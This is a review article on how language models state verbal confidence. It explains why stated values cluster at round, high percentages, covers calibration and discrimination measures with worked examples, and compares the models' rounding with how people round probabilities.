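# Clustering of language models' stated confidence at round and high percentages

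## How a model is asked for its confidence and how the answer is judged

Large language models sometimes answer questions incorrectly, so researchers and developers often ask them to state how likely each answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100 percent. This number is the model's stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence. A reader can use it to decide whether to check an answer, and software can use it to pass doubtful cases to a person.

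For either purpose, the stated confidence has to vary with the question, but often it hardly does. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven fairly small models the same 524 trivia questions of varying difficulty. The models answered between 59 and 76 percent of them correctly, yet on average 91.7 percent of the stated values were 95 or higher. The values also cluster in larger models. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. It gave only eight different confidence values over the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers had a stated confidence of exactly 95.

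### Where the number comes from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, numbers or single digits. At each step it computes a probability, called the token probability, for every token it could write next. These probabilities depend on all the tokens so far and sum to one (*Certain but not Probable?*, 2025). The software then selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Under greedy decoding it always selects the most probable token, so the same question gets the same reply each time. It can also draw tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

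Training sets these probabilities, usually in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. It can then plausibly continue almost any passage, but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests paired with suitable replies. The difference matters for confidence because, in preliminary runs, Cacioli found that a version of Llama 3 that had only been pretrained stated no confidence when it simply continued a text of questions and answers.

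Preference tuning comes last. People compare replies and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score replies as those people would. They then adjust the language model towards replies that score well. A common form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. None of this training explicitly teaches the model what 80 percent means. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) pointed out that developers had not explicitly built such models to express uncertainty in text, and that the expressions of uncertainty in the training text came mostly from people and were often inaccurate.

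The request itself can be very short. After telling the model that it was answering trivia questions, Cacioli added one instruction: "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." The prompt (the text given to the model) that Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, used is fuller and fairly typical. It contains:

- the question, with its answer options if there are any;
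- a request for a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (complete certainty);
- a fixed layout for the reply, with the answer on one line and the confidence on the next.

The prompt requires a whole number because, in pilot runs without this requirement, about 8 percent of replies contained a decimal or a range such as 85–90. Other researchers use different prompts. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) requests the number separately, after the model has answered, and defines 70 as moderate confidence. Some prompts use a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.85 means 85 percent.

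In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a model was asked how many bolts of fabric go into a robe that needs two blue ones and half as many white ones. It replied "3, 85%". The model produced the 85 in the same way as the 3, by writing probable tokens one after another. In the models that Merdjanovska and colleagues tested, "95" consists of two tokens, a 9 and then a 5, each with its own probabilities. The training method in *ConfTuner* (2025) treats each whole number from 0 to 100 as one token that follows the fixed word "Confidence:". In both cases the number is text, so anything that makes some numbers more likely than others in text can affect it, as can what the model has learned about the question.

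Researchers can also measure confidence without asking for it, by reading off the token probability of the answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, set the two side by side. Asked for 952 − 55, the model GPT-3 answers 897. It can then write "61%" as its confidence, or a researcher can look up how probable the tokens of "897" were. For an answer of several tokens, a₁ to a_L, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) multiplies their probabilities:

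$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid \text{all earlier text})$$

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its probability is 0.72.

Such products can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared three models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and found that fewer than 1 percent of token probabilities were multiples of five percent, whereas the stated values often were. The two quantities also differ in meaning, because a token probability applies to a particular wording. Lin and colleagues note that a claim that can be phrased in many ways may have a low probability in each phrasing.

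Stated confidence and token probability also differ in size. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the mean token probability on the same answers. Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be somewhat higher than stated confidence. But their models had reasoned in writing before answering, so the text often already named the answer, which makes repeating it very probable.

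The tokens of the confidence number also have probabilities. If a model gives "95" a probability of 0.7, that is the probability of writing "95" rather than another number, not the probability that the answer is right.

### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy: of the answers given 80 percent, 80 percent are right, and the same holds at every other value. In symbols, with p for the stated confidence written as a fraction,

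$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid p = x) = x \quad \text{for every } x \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and a stated 80 percent is compatible with both. It is also different from accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that has zero calibration error because it answers every question wrongly and states 0 percent confidence each time.

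The ten invented answers below make the usual scores easy to check by hand. The third column shows the model's stated confidence, and the last two show other numbers it might have written for the same answers.

| Answer | Result | Stated confidence | Lowered by 30 | Finer values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 100 | 70 | 99 |
| B | right | 100 | 70 | 98 |
| C | right | 95 | 65 | 97 |
| D | right | 95 | 65 | 96 |
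| E | wrong | 95 | 65 | 94 |
| F | right | 95 | 65 | 93 |
| G | wrong | 90 | 60 | 91 |
| H | right | 80 | 50 | 82 |
| I | wrong | 80 | 50 | 84 |
| J | wrong | 60 | 30 | 62 |

Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 60 percent. The mean stated confidence is 89 percent. Michael and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean the mean stated confidence minus accuracy, which here is 29 percentage points. The ceiling rate, the share of answers with a stated confidence of 95 percent or more, is 60 percent.

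The most common calibration score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign, and then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

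Here N is the number of answers, M the number of bins and n_m the number of answers in bin m, while acc_m and conf_m are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Dai and Wang use ten bins of equal width as their default. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers at exactly 100 percent, and with their bins the stated values in the table give:

- At 100: two answers, both right, with a gap of 0.
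- From 90 to 99: five answers with a mean confidence of 94, of which three are right (60 percent), with a gap of 34.
- From 80 to 89: two answers at 80, one of them right, with a gap of 30.
- From 60 to 69: one answer at 60, which is wrong, with a gap of 60.

The weighted average is (2×0 + 5×34 + 2×30 + 1×60) / 10 = 29 points, or 0.29 on the scale from 0 to 1 that most papers use. It equals the overconfidence because no bin in this example is underconfident. When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, their errors partly cancel in the overconfidence, which is a signed difference, but not in the ECE.

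Discrimination is a separate matter: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual score is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the score has a simpler reading. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random; the AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence. Two answers with the same stated confidence form a tie, which the number cannot rank, and a tie counts as half:

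$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{right answers} \times \text{wrong answers}}$$

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. A and B rank above all four wrong answers, so together they score 8 points. C, D and F each tie with E and rank above G, I and J, so each scores 3.5. H ranks below E and G, ties with I and ranks above J, so it scores 1.5. The total is 20, and 20/24 is about 0.83. A score of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and random numbers would average 0.5.

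A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. Lowering every stated value by 30 points, as in the fourth column, cuts the ECE from 29 points to 11 but leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the order of the answers stays the same. If the model had written 60 for every answer, the ECE would be zero, since 60 percent of the answers are right, but the AUROC would be 0.5, since every pair would be a tie. A user could tell from those values how accurate the model is overall, but not which answers to check.

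### Rounding and height

A model that always states its confidence as 95 shows two separate features, rounding and height. Rounding means that the model uses few distinct values, mostly multiples of five. Researchers measure it by counting the distinct values or by calculating the share that are multiples of five, which would be about 21 percent if the answers were spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Height means that the values lie near the top of the scale, and researchers measure it with the mean and the ceiling rate.

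Confidence values can be round without being high, and vice versa. In the table, the lowered values are all multiples of five, but none is above 70. The finer values include no multiples of five and no ties, but their mean is 89.6 and their ECE is 29.6 points, both almost the same as for the original numbers.

In actual models, too, how often the stated percentages are round can vary separately from how high they are. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. On this task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a mean stated confidence of 49.8 percent, but 98.8 percent of its values were multiples of five. Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed nearly the reverse on true-or-false trivia, with a mean of 95.6 percent and 46.1 percent multiples of five. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro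 showed neither feature on the age task. Its mean was 53.4 percent, and 18 percent of its values were multiples of five, close to the share that an even spread would give.

The usual measures of rounding and of high confidence overlap at the top of the scale, because 95 and 100 are multiples of five. A model that always answered 100 because it was certain would count as perfectly rounded, even if it had no habit of rounding. The share of answers that are multiples of five is therefore most informative on tasks where the stated values spread over the middle of the scale.

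A model is overconfident only when its stated confidence exceeds its actual accuracy, so a model that is right 95 times in 100 should state 95 percent. On the age task, when a guess counted as correct within 20 years, the models tested by Michael and colleagues stated 80.5 percent on average, which was too low because the true probability was 92 percent. When the guess had to fall within one year, they stated 34.2 percent, far above the true 9.6 percent.

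Stated confidence can also be high on a scale that leaves nothing to round. In an experiment in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model rated its certainty from 1 to 5 and expressed certainty 80 percent of the time in situations that called for uncertainty. When the same model used words instead, the figure was 14 percent.

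## What values models state, and how often they are right

In an early study, Xiong and colleagues found that five models widely used in 2023 mostly stated their confidence as multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA 2 70B, and the smaller open model Vicuna 13B. The eight question sets covered arithmetic, counting, dates, sports, everyday reasoning, law and business ethics. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, defined as how likely the answer was to be true.

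The models' accuracy was often far lower than their stated confidence. Averaged over the eight sets, the ECE ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.52 for GPT-3. GPT-3 did worst on GSM8K, which contains school-level math word problems, with an ECE of 0.83. Stated confidence cannot exceed 100 percent, so a model that is overconfident by 83 points can have answered at most 17 percent of the questions correctly. The stated values were also a poor guide to which answers were right. The average AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63, and random numbers would score 0.5.

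### Measurements from 2026

Newer models still use very few values. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight when judging film reviews (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98). All but 98 are multiples of five, and neither 80 nor 100 occurs. On three other tasks (rating reviews in five grades, classifying products and sorting questions by topic), the same model used 11 or 12 distinct values. Across the four tasks, the five most common values accounted for 92 percent of its answers on average. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same concentration, and reasoning in writing first made no difference for either model.

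The strongest evidence on the level of stated confidence comes from the trivia test that Cacioli ran on seven small models. In a preregistration published before he collected the data, he predicted that the ceiling rate, the share of answers given a confidence of 95 percent or more, would average above 60 percent. It averaged 91.7 percent and ranged from 72.4 to 96.8 percent across the models. Two of them, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never stated less than 50 percent in over 500 answers each.

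The test was limited to one short prompt, one set of trivia questions (TriviaQA), greedy decoding and models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Some replies also contained no readable confidence, which was more common with right answers (18.8 percent) than with wrong ones (10.1 percent). When Cacioli counted those replies as unvarying responses too, the mean ceiling rate hardly changed, at 92.7 percent.

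He also cites *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2026), which found the same clustering of stated confidence at high percentages on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two sets of short factual questions.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the broadest collection of stated confidence from larger models. In March and April 2026, Cacioli asked 33 models from eight families up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The atlas concentrates on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it also shows that some models rarely use the middle of the scale, since five of the 33 never stated a confidence of 50.

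Cacioli's software wrongly entered 50 when it could not find a confidence in a reply. This happened in 980 of 1,500 replies from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, so the first version of the atlas described the model's confidence as unusually varied and almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Removing these values raised the model's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.80. Because the software that reads the replies can create a cluster in the middle of the scale, published distributions are easier to trust when researchers also report how many replies had no readable number.

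The software that extracts stated confidence can also pick up the wrong number. DeepSeek-R1 shows its reasoning before it answers, and on 82 questions the software took a confidence from the reasoning that differed from the final one. The confidences from the reasoning averaged 82.0, and the final ones averaged 87.4.

### Dai and Wang's six models

Dai and Wang give the most detailed published count of the confidence values models state, though their main purpose was to compare the ordinary scale with altered ones. Using the ordinary scale, they tested six models on 1,000 MMLU questions, the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The figures below are averages over the three sets.

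| Model | Most common value (share of answers) | Three most common values | Distinct values | Right at the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

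Between 88.7 and 96.5 percent of the stated confidence values were multiples of five. If the last column is correct, each of the six models was overconfident at the value it used most. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 percent confidence on about two thirds of the questions and was wrong on a fifth of those.

That column is doubtful because the paper's accuracies are too low for these models. On GSM8K, the paper reports 78 percent for GPT-5.2 and 75 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Xiong and colleagues recorded 93.6 percent for the much older GPT-4. Both prompts asked for step-by-step work, so the wording does not explain the difference. On MMLU, the paper reports 82 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in Cacioli's atlas the same model made only 69 errors in 1,346 questions, an accuracy of 95 percent. The two samples of MMLU questions differ, but hardly enough to account for 13 points.

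Some of the printed numbers also contradict one another. One of them is the entropy, which measures in bits how widely the answers spread over the available values:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of answers with value i. The entropy is 0 bits if a model always writes the same number and 6.66 bits if it uses all 101 values equally often. The paper reports entropies for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 that are lower than its table allows. In the table, 68.4 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers have the most common value, 23.7 percent have one of the next two, and 7.9 percent have any other value. The entropy is lowest when the shares are as uneven as possible, but the third most common value cannot have fewer answers than the fourth. The minimum is therefore close to the entropy for shares of 68.4, 15.8, 7.9 and 7.9 percent, which is 0.37 + 0.42 + 0.29 + 0.29 = 1.37 bits.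 The paper reports 0.95. For GPT-5.2 the minimum is about 1.85 bits, and the paper reports 1.42.

The AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is impossible too. The paper's shares and accuracies imply that about 60 percent of this model's wrong answers had a stated confidence of 100, and a right answer can at best tie with those. The highest possible AUROC, calculated for each of the three question sets and then averaged, is therefore about 0.62.

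Another oddity is that in all six models, the gap between the most common stated value and the actual accuracy at that value grows by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K, and by four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA. For GPT-5.2, whose most common value is 95, the gaps are 6, 10 and 14 points. For Qwen3-30B they are 25, 29 and 33. Such regularity would be a remarkable coincidence in measured data.

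None of this shows where the errors arose. The paper's general finding, that stated confidence clusters at a few round values near the top of the scale, matches what other researchers found with other models. But this paper alone is not enough to support a conclusion about how often models are right when they state 95 or 100 percent.

### When a high value is deserved

To judge whether a high confidence value is justified, we need to know how often the answers given with it are correct. Few papers report this for each value, but readers can often estimate it from other published figures.

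In the film-review task, at least 98 percent of the answers Qwen3-32B gave at 95 percent confidence were right, so the model was slightly underconfident there. Merdjanovska and colleagues report that after they discarded the 39.7 percent of answers with the lowest confidence, 98.7 percent of the rest were right. More than half of all the answers were at exactly 95, so these must make up most of the rest, and the 98 percent figure holds even if they include every remaining error. Across the four tasks, the model's ECE averaged 0.235, so its confidence matched its accuracy far less well on the other three.

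The small models in Cacioli's trivia test were overconfident when they stated high values. Six of the seven stated a confidence of 95 or more on over 87 percent of their answers, yet none of the seven got more than 76 percent of the questions right. Even if every right answer was among the confident ones, at most 76/87, or about 87 percent, of the confident answers were right, and for most of these models the true figure must be lower.

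High stated values can also become better calibrated without changing, when the model gets better at the task. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, its ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.31 to 0.064, because its accuracy rose while its stated values stayed between 80 and 100. Much the same has happened on MMLU as models have improved. In Cacioli's atlas, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were right on 95.1 percent of the questions. A model with that accuracy would be almost perfectly calibrated if it stated 95 every time.

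Harder questions are therefore a better test of whether models lower their stated confidence when they should. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested small models on five sets of questions, with several prompt wordings and 500 questions for each combination. The hardest set was MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. On that set, five models stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. The last column below estimates mean stated confidence by adding the ECE to the accuracy, which is roughly right because the models were overconfident almost throughout.

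| Model | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | ECE of stated confidence | Approximate mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 0.78 | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 0.63 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 0.67 | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 0.71 | 98% |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.61 | 90% |

The main prompt required a decimal between 0 and 1, so these figures are not strictly percentages. With a second prompt that required a percentage, all five models were still overconfident, and the results for four of them changed by less than 10 points.

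On the four easier sets, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability, and sometimes better. Calibration was worse on MMLU-Pro because stated confidence stayed high when accuracy fell sharply. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B did little better than random guessing among ten options, but its mean stated confidence was about 94 percent.

### Why low values should be rare on multiple-choice questions

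Low values are sometimes rare for good reason. On a multiple-choice question, even a random guess has some chance of being right, and a model's stated confidence should reflect that chance.

Suppose that a question has K options, exactly one of which is right, and that the model gives them probabilities p₁ to p_K. These sum to 1, so their average is 1/K, and the largest of them cannot be below the average:

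$$\max_i p_i \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i = \frac{1}{K}$$

If a model picks the option it rates most likely out of K options, its confidence should never be below 1/K. This floor is 50 percent for a true-or-false question, 25 percent with four options and 10 percent with ten. MMLU questions have four options, so a well-calibrated model should state no values below 25 on them. The film reviews had two possible labels, positive and negative, so the lowest value Qwen3-32B used there, 60, was close to the floor of 50.

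The 1/K minimum applies only when the K options include the right answer and the model picks the option it gives the highest probability. If the right answer is missing, the probabilities of the listed options can sum to less than 1. A model that picks another option can also properly state less than 1/K. Trick questions can push a model's accuracy below 1/K because its probabilities are wrong, but the highest of those probabilities must still be at least 1/K to be consistent.

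The wording of the prompt can also affect what a stated number means. The prompt in Cacioli's atlas described 0 as a "pure guess" and 100 as certain, so a model that picks one of four options blindly might reasonably write 0, although it has a 25 percent chance of being right. Its number would then be a rating of knowledge rather than a probability, and comparing it with accuracy would make the model look underconfident. Dai and Wang's prompt has a similar ambiguity, since it describes the lowest value as "no confidence at all".

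Open questions have no such floor. If a model has to name a person or a year, there may be thousands of possible answers, and even the best guess may have only a few percent chance of being right. In the lifespan task described earlier, only 9.6 percent of guesses were within one year of the truth. TriviaQA questions are also open, so the floor cannot explain why the seven small models almost never stated low values there.

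The floor also doesn't explain values of 90 or more on hard multiple-choice questions. With ten options it is only 10 percent, and the five models on MMLU-Pro stayed far above that. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected a confidence for each of a question's four options, which should add up to 100 percent. When each option appeared as the model's own answer, the total averaged between about 198 and 315 percent, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. That is 50 to 79 percent per option, where the average should be 25. When the option appeared as the user's answer, the total was lower, at about 135 to 243 percent.

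### Models and tasks with more varied values

Models often state values near the top of the scale, but some tasks produce lower ones. In the lifespan task, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both averaged about 50 percent. Confidence falls in between when models score texts. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers rate texts on thirteen qualities and state their confidence in each rating from 0 to 1. The values were still round and concentrated in a narrow range, with about 30 percent at exactly 0.80 and more than four fifths between 0.70 and 0.95. These ratings have no right answer, so the paper checked whether a model's confidence was lower when its score differed from the consensus of the seven, and found almost no relation.

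Some models have also shown a wider spread on ordinary questions. In *How Do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran and colleagues reported graded values from Google's Gemma 3 27B. Cacioli cites this result as a reason not to extend his own findings to larger models.

The graded values that Kumaran and colleagues found for Gemma 3 27B do not carry over to every kind of question and prompt. In Cacioli's atlas, the same model stated 70 percent or more on nearly all of the 321 MMLU questions it got wrong. Its successor, Gemma 4 31B, later got most of those questions right, and Gemma 3's stated confidence on that subset had averaged 94.8 percent. Gemma 3's AUROC was only 0.565.

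On questions that both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 got wrong, and where Opus 4.1 had stated at least 70 percent confidence, mean stated confidence fell from 89.1 percent for Opus 4.1 to 81.2 percent for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 got 31 questions wrong that Opus 4.1 had answered correctly, and its stated confidence on them averaged 71.5 percent. Gemma 4 31B averaged 90.8 percent on the questions it got wrong that Gemma 3 had answered correctly. An average of 71.5 percent is still high for wrong answers, but it gives users some warning.

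Claude Opus 4.6's AUROC of 0.806 also rules out the extreme clustering seen in small models. A wrong answer at the highest confidence a model states can at best tie with a right answer, and AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking. If a share w of the wrong answers have that confidence, the AUROC cannot exceed 1 − w/2. An AUROC of 0.806 therefore limits w to at most 39 percent, so at least 61 percent of the wrong answers had a lower stated confidence.

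Qwen2.5 7B was far too confident in one experiment and not confident enough in another. It was among the models with a high ceiling rate in Cacioli's trivia test, but in one condition of *Not One Belief* (2026), which measured confidence over the course of a conversation, its mean stated confidence on 195 TriviaQA questions was about 30 points below its accuracy. *Not One Belief* also reports that a Llama 3 model's values clustered at 0, but it marks these readings as untrustworthy, so they are weak evidence that the model's confidence was really that low.

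Wording probably accounts for part of such differences. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three formats for requesting confidence, one of them a whole number from 0 to 100. If the formats measured the same thing, a question with high confidence in one would usually have high confidence in the others. The researchers had set a correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for calling the measure stable. All three pairs of formats fell well short of it, and one pair had a correlation of −0.07. A distribution of stated values therefore depends on the prompt and the set of questions as well as the model, and it may look quite different when one of these changes.

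### The newest models

Researchers do not yet seem to have published a count of the confidence values stated by any model released in the second half of 2026. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, October 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and asked them for a whole-number probability from 1 to 100, but it reported calibration rather than how often the models gave each number.

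Their results still give an idea of how concentrated the values are. To estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from a sample of 200 answers, the researchers divided its answers into at most five bands of stated confidence. The estimate was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when they checked the same number of answers in every band, but by only 2.46 points when they checked more in the larger bands. Equal sampling loses that much precision only if one band holds most of the answers. With five bands, the two errors imply that at least about two thirds of GPT-5.5's answers fell into a single band. That band is most likely the top one, from 80 to 100, since the model was right on 80.5 percent of the questions.

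Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of the models on MMLU-Pro, where it answered 87 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers also tested eight models, six of them from the first ten, on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, a harder set that includes images. Accuracy ranged from 27.2 to 63.5 percent, and all eight models were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's mean stated confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy, while the largest gap among the eight was 59.6 points. The best recent models' stated confidence seems to be much closer to their accuracy than the small models' is, but even the best models are overconfident on hard questions.

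## Why the numbers are round: habits of writing and tests with unusual scales

The main explanation for the rounding is pretraining. People mostly write round percentages, so a model that has learned to predict their text tends to write one too when a user asks for its confidence.

A model picks up these frequencies because of the way pretraining works. At each token of the training text, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. It then adjusts the model to make the penalty smaller. Suppose that after a certain kind of text the number i comes next in a share f_i of cases, and that the model gives it a probability of q_i. The average penalty is

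$$L = -\sum_i f_i \log q_i$$

A language model's training loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the real frequencies in the text, so training moves them towards those frequencies. If people write 95 ten times as often as 94 in some context, a well-trained model will give 95 about ten times the probability of 94 there.

The preference can become much stronger in the model's replies. Suppose a model's knowledge about a question fits every confidence from 92 to 96 equally well, but 95 is ten times as common in similar text as each of the other four numbers. Then 95 has a probability of 10/14, or about 71 percent. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable number, so the model writes 95 every time.

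A count of all the percentages in a collection of text is only a rough guide to what a model will write after "Confidence:". The relevant percentages are those that follow a question, an answer and a request for a confidence level, and such passages are probably rare in ordinary text.

### Percentages in pretraining text

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted the percentages in the first million samples of the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. The counts peak at multiples of five and ten, with marked spikes at 50, 95 and 100.

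Many of these numbers don't express how sure anyone is. Scientific papers contain the phrase "95% confidence interval", food is labeled "100% organic", and web page code often sets the width of an element to 100%. To see how people use "100%" in prose, Zhou and colleagues removed the code and read 100 examples, half from posts asking questions and half from posts answering them. In 44 of the examples the phrase was negated, as in "not always 100% reliable", and half of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only 3 of the 100 expressed full certainty.

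An experiment in the same paper suggests that models learn such habits of speech along with the numbers. The researchers put phrases such as "I'm 90% sure it's..." after a question and had GPT-3 complete the sentence. They used seven phrasings, four sets of questions and percentages from 0 to 100. The percentage in the prompt was a poor guide to accuracy. On TriviaQA, the model completed "I'm 90% sure it's..." correctly only 57 percent of the time. Accuracy usually peaked at percentages between 70 and 90 and fell at 100. In 21 of 28 combinations of phrasing and question set, the right answer had a lower probability after "100%" than after "90%". The researchers suggest this is because "100%" so often comes with a negation or an exaggeration in ordinary text. The prompts supplied the percentage, however, so the experiment did not test how a model chooses one to state its own confidence.

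The count in the Pile fits the rounding well, because multiples of five are common both there and in models' answers. It fits the choice among round numbers less well. The spikes at 95 and 100 match two of the values that models use most, but 50 is also very common in the text and rare in the answers, so models don't simply write percentages as often as they occur in the Pile.

Context may explain part of the mismatch. A 50 in running text can be a discount, a majority or a share of a mixture, and a model can learn that such numbers do not belong after a request for confidence. But by the same argument, models should also state 100 less often, since people rarely use "100%" to say they are certain.

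People who answer questions online also don't generally sound sure of themselves. In the part of the Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, Zhou and colleagues found "I'm sure" and "It must be" 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. They found "It could be" and "Maybe it's" 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. A model that imitated these answers would hedge, so the frequencies in pretraining text are a poor explanation for why the numbers are high, though they plausibly explain why the numbers are round. Preference tuning is a more plausible cause of the high numbers.

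### How people round probabilities

Surveys provide a closer comparison than running text because respondents give probabilities on request, much as a prompted model does. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) analyses answers to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. From 2002 to 2014, the survey included 53 questions about the "percent chance" of future events, which respondents could answer with any whole number from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for four of these questions.

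| Percent chance of... | Exactly 50 | 0 or 100 | Other multiples of 10 | Other multiples of 5 | Any other number | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| living to 75 or more | 21.9% | 20.4% | 39.0% | 13.4% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| the stock market rising within a year | 33.5% | 9.0% | 38.7% | 9.5% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| losing one's job within a year | 12.9% | 40.5% | 32.1% | 9.8% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| paying over $8,000 in medical costs within a year | 7.9% | 26.0% | 41.9% | 16.2% | 7.1% | 0.9% |

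Across all 53 questions, between 93 and 99 percent of the numbers people gave were multiples of five. Dai and Wang's six models gave multiples of five 89 to 97 percent of the time on the ordinary scale, about as often as people or slightly less. Rounding alone is therefore not evidence of a fault specific to language models.

People also round more coarsely in the middle of the scale than near its ends. About half of the respondents gave finer answers below 25 and above 75 than in between, and only about 5 percent did the opposite. Small differences often matter more near the ends. For example, a risk of 1 percent is half a risk of 2 percent, while risks of 51 and 52 percent are nearly the same. Qwen3-32B's film-review values show a faint parallel, in that the only number that was not a multiple of five was 98.

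Survey respondents differ most clearly from models in how often they answer 50. The share of 50s ranged from 2 percent on one question about receiving money from relatives or others to 33.5 percent on the stock market question. Giustinelli and colleagues cite a hypothesis from earlier research that some people say 50 to mean that they do not know. A model that had picked up this habit would write 50 when it could not tell whether its answer was right. The comparison is not quite fair, because a survey asks about an event that will or will not happen, whereas a model rates the answer it chose as most likely. But on Cacioli's open trivia questions, the small models were often wrong and still hardly ever wrote a value near 50.

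Why people round is less clear. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found that some people round more than others. They considered that people might round to keep communication simple or to show that they know the probability only roughly. They suggested reading each answer as a range whose width depends on how the same person answers other questions. If someone uses only multiples of ten, for instance, an answer of 60 stands for anything from 55 to 65.

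Later evidence suggests that people often round for simplicity. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, asked German households why they had rounded their probabilities for future inflation. Only 14 percent gave uncertainty as the reason, and most said that a round number was simpler or was what they really expected. The households that rounded because of uncertainty were not measurably more uncertain than the others, and Dovern and Glas warn against treating a round answer as a sign of doubt. The same caution applies to a model that has learned from such answers, because giving 90 instead of 88 is not evidence that the model is unsure.

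People also round numbers other than probabilities. When people rated their own health on a numerical scale that ended at 100, 89 percent of the scores ended in 0 and another 9 percent in 5, according to *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*. *Psychological AI* describes people who give the time to the nearest five or fifteen minutes even when they wear a digital watch. It also reports that people who saw rounded figures in a news article later recalled numbers closer to the exact ones than people who had read the exact figures. Writers thus have good reason to round, and pretraining text contains their rounded numbers.

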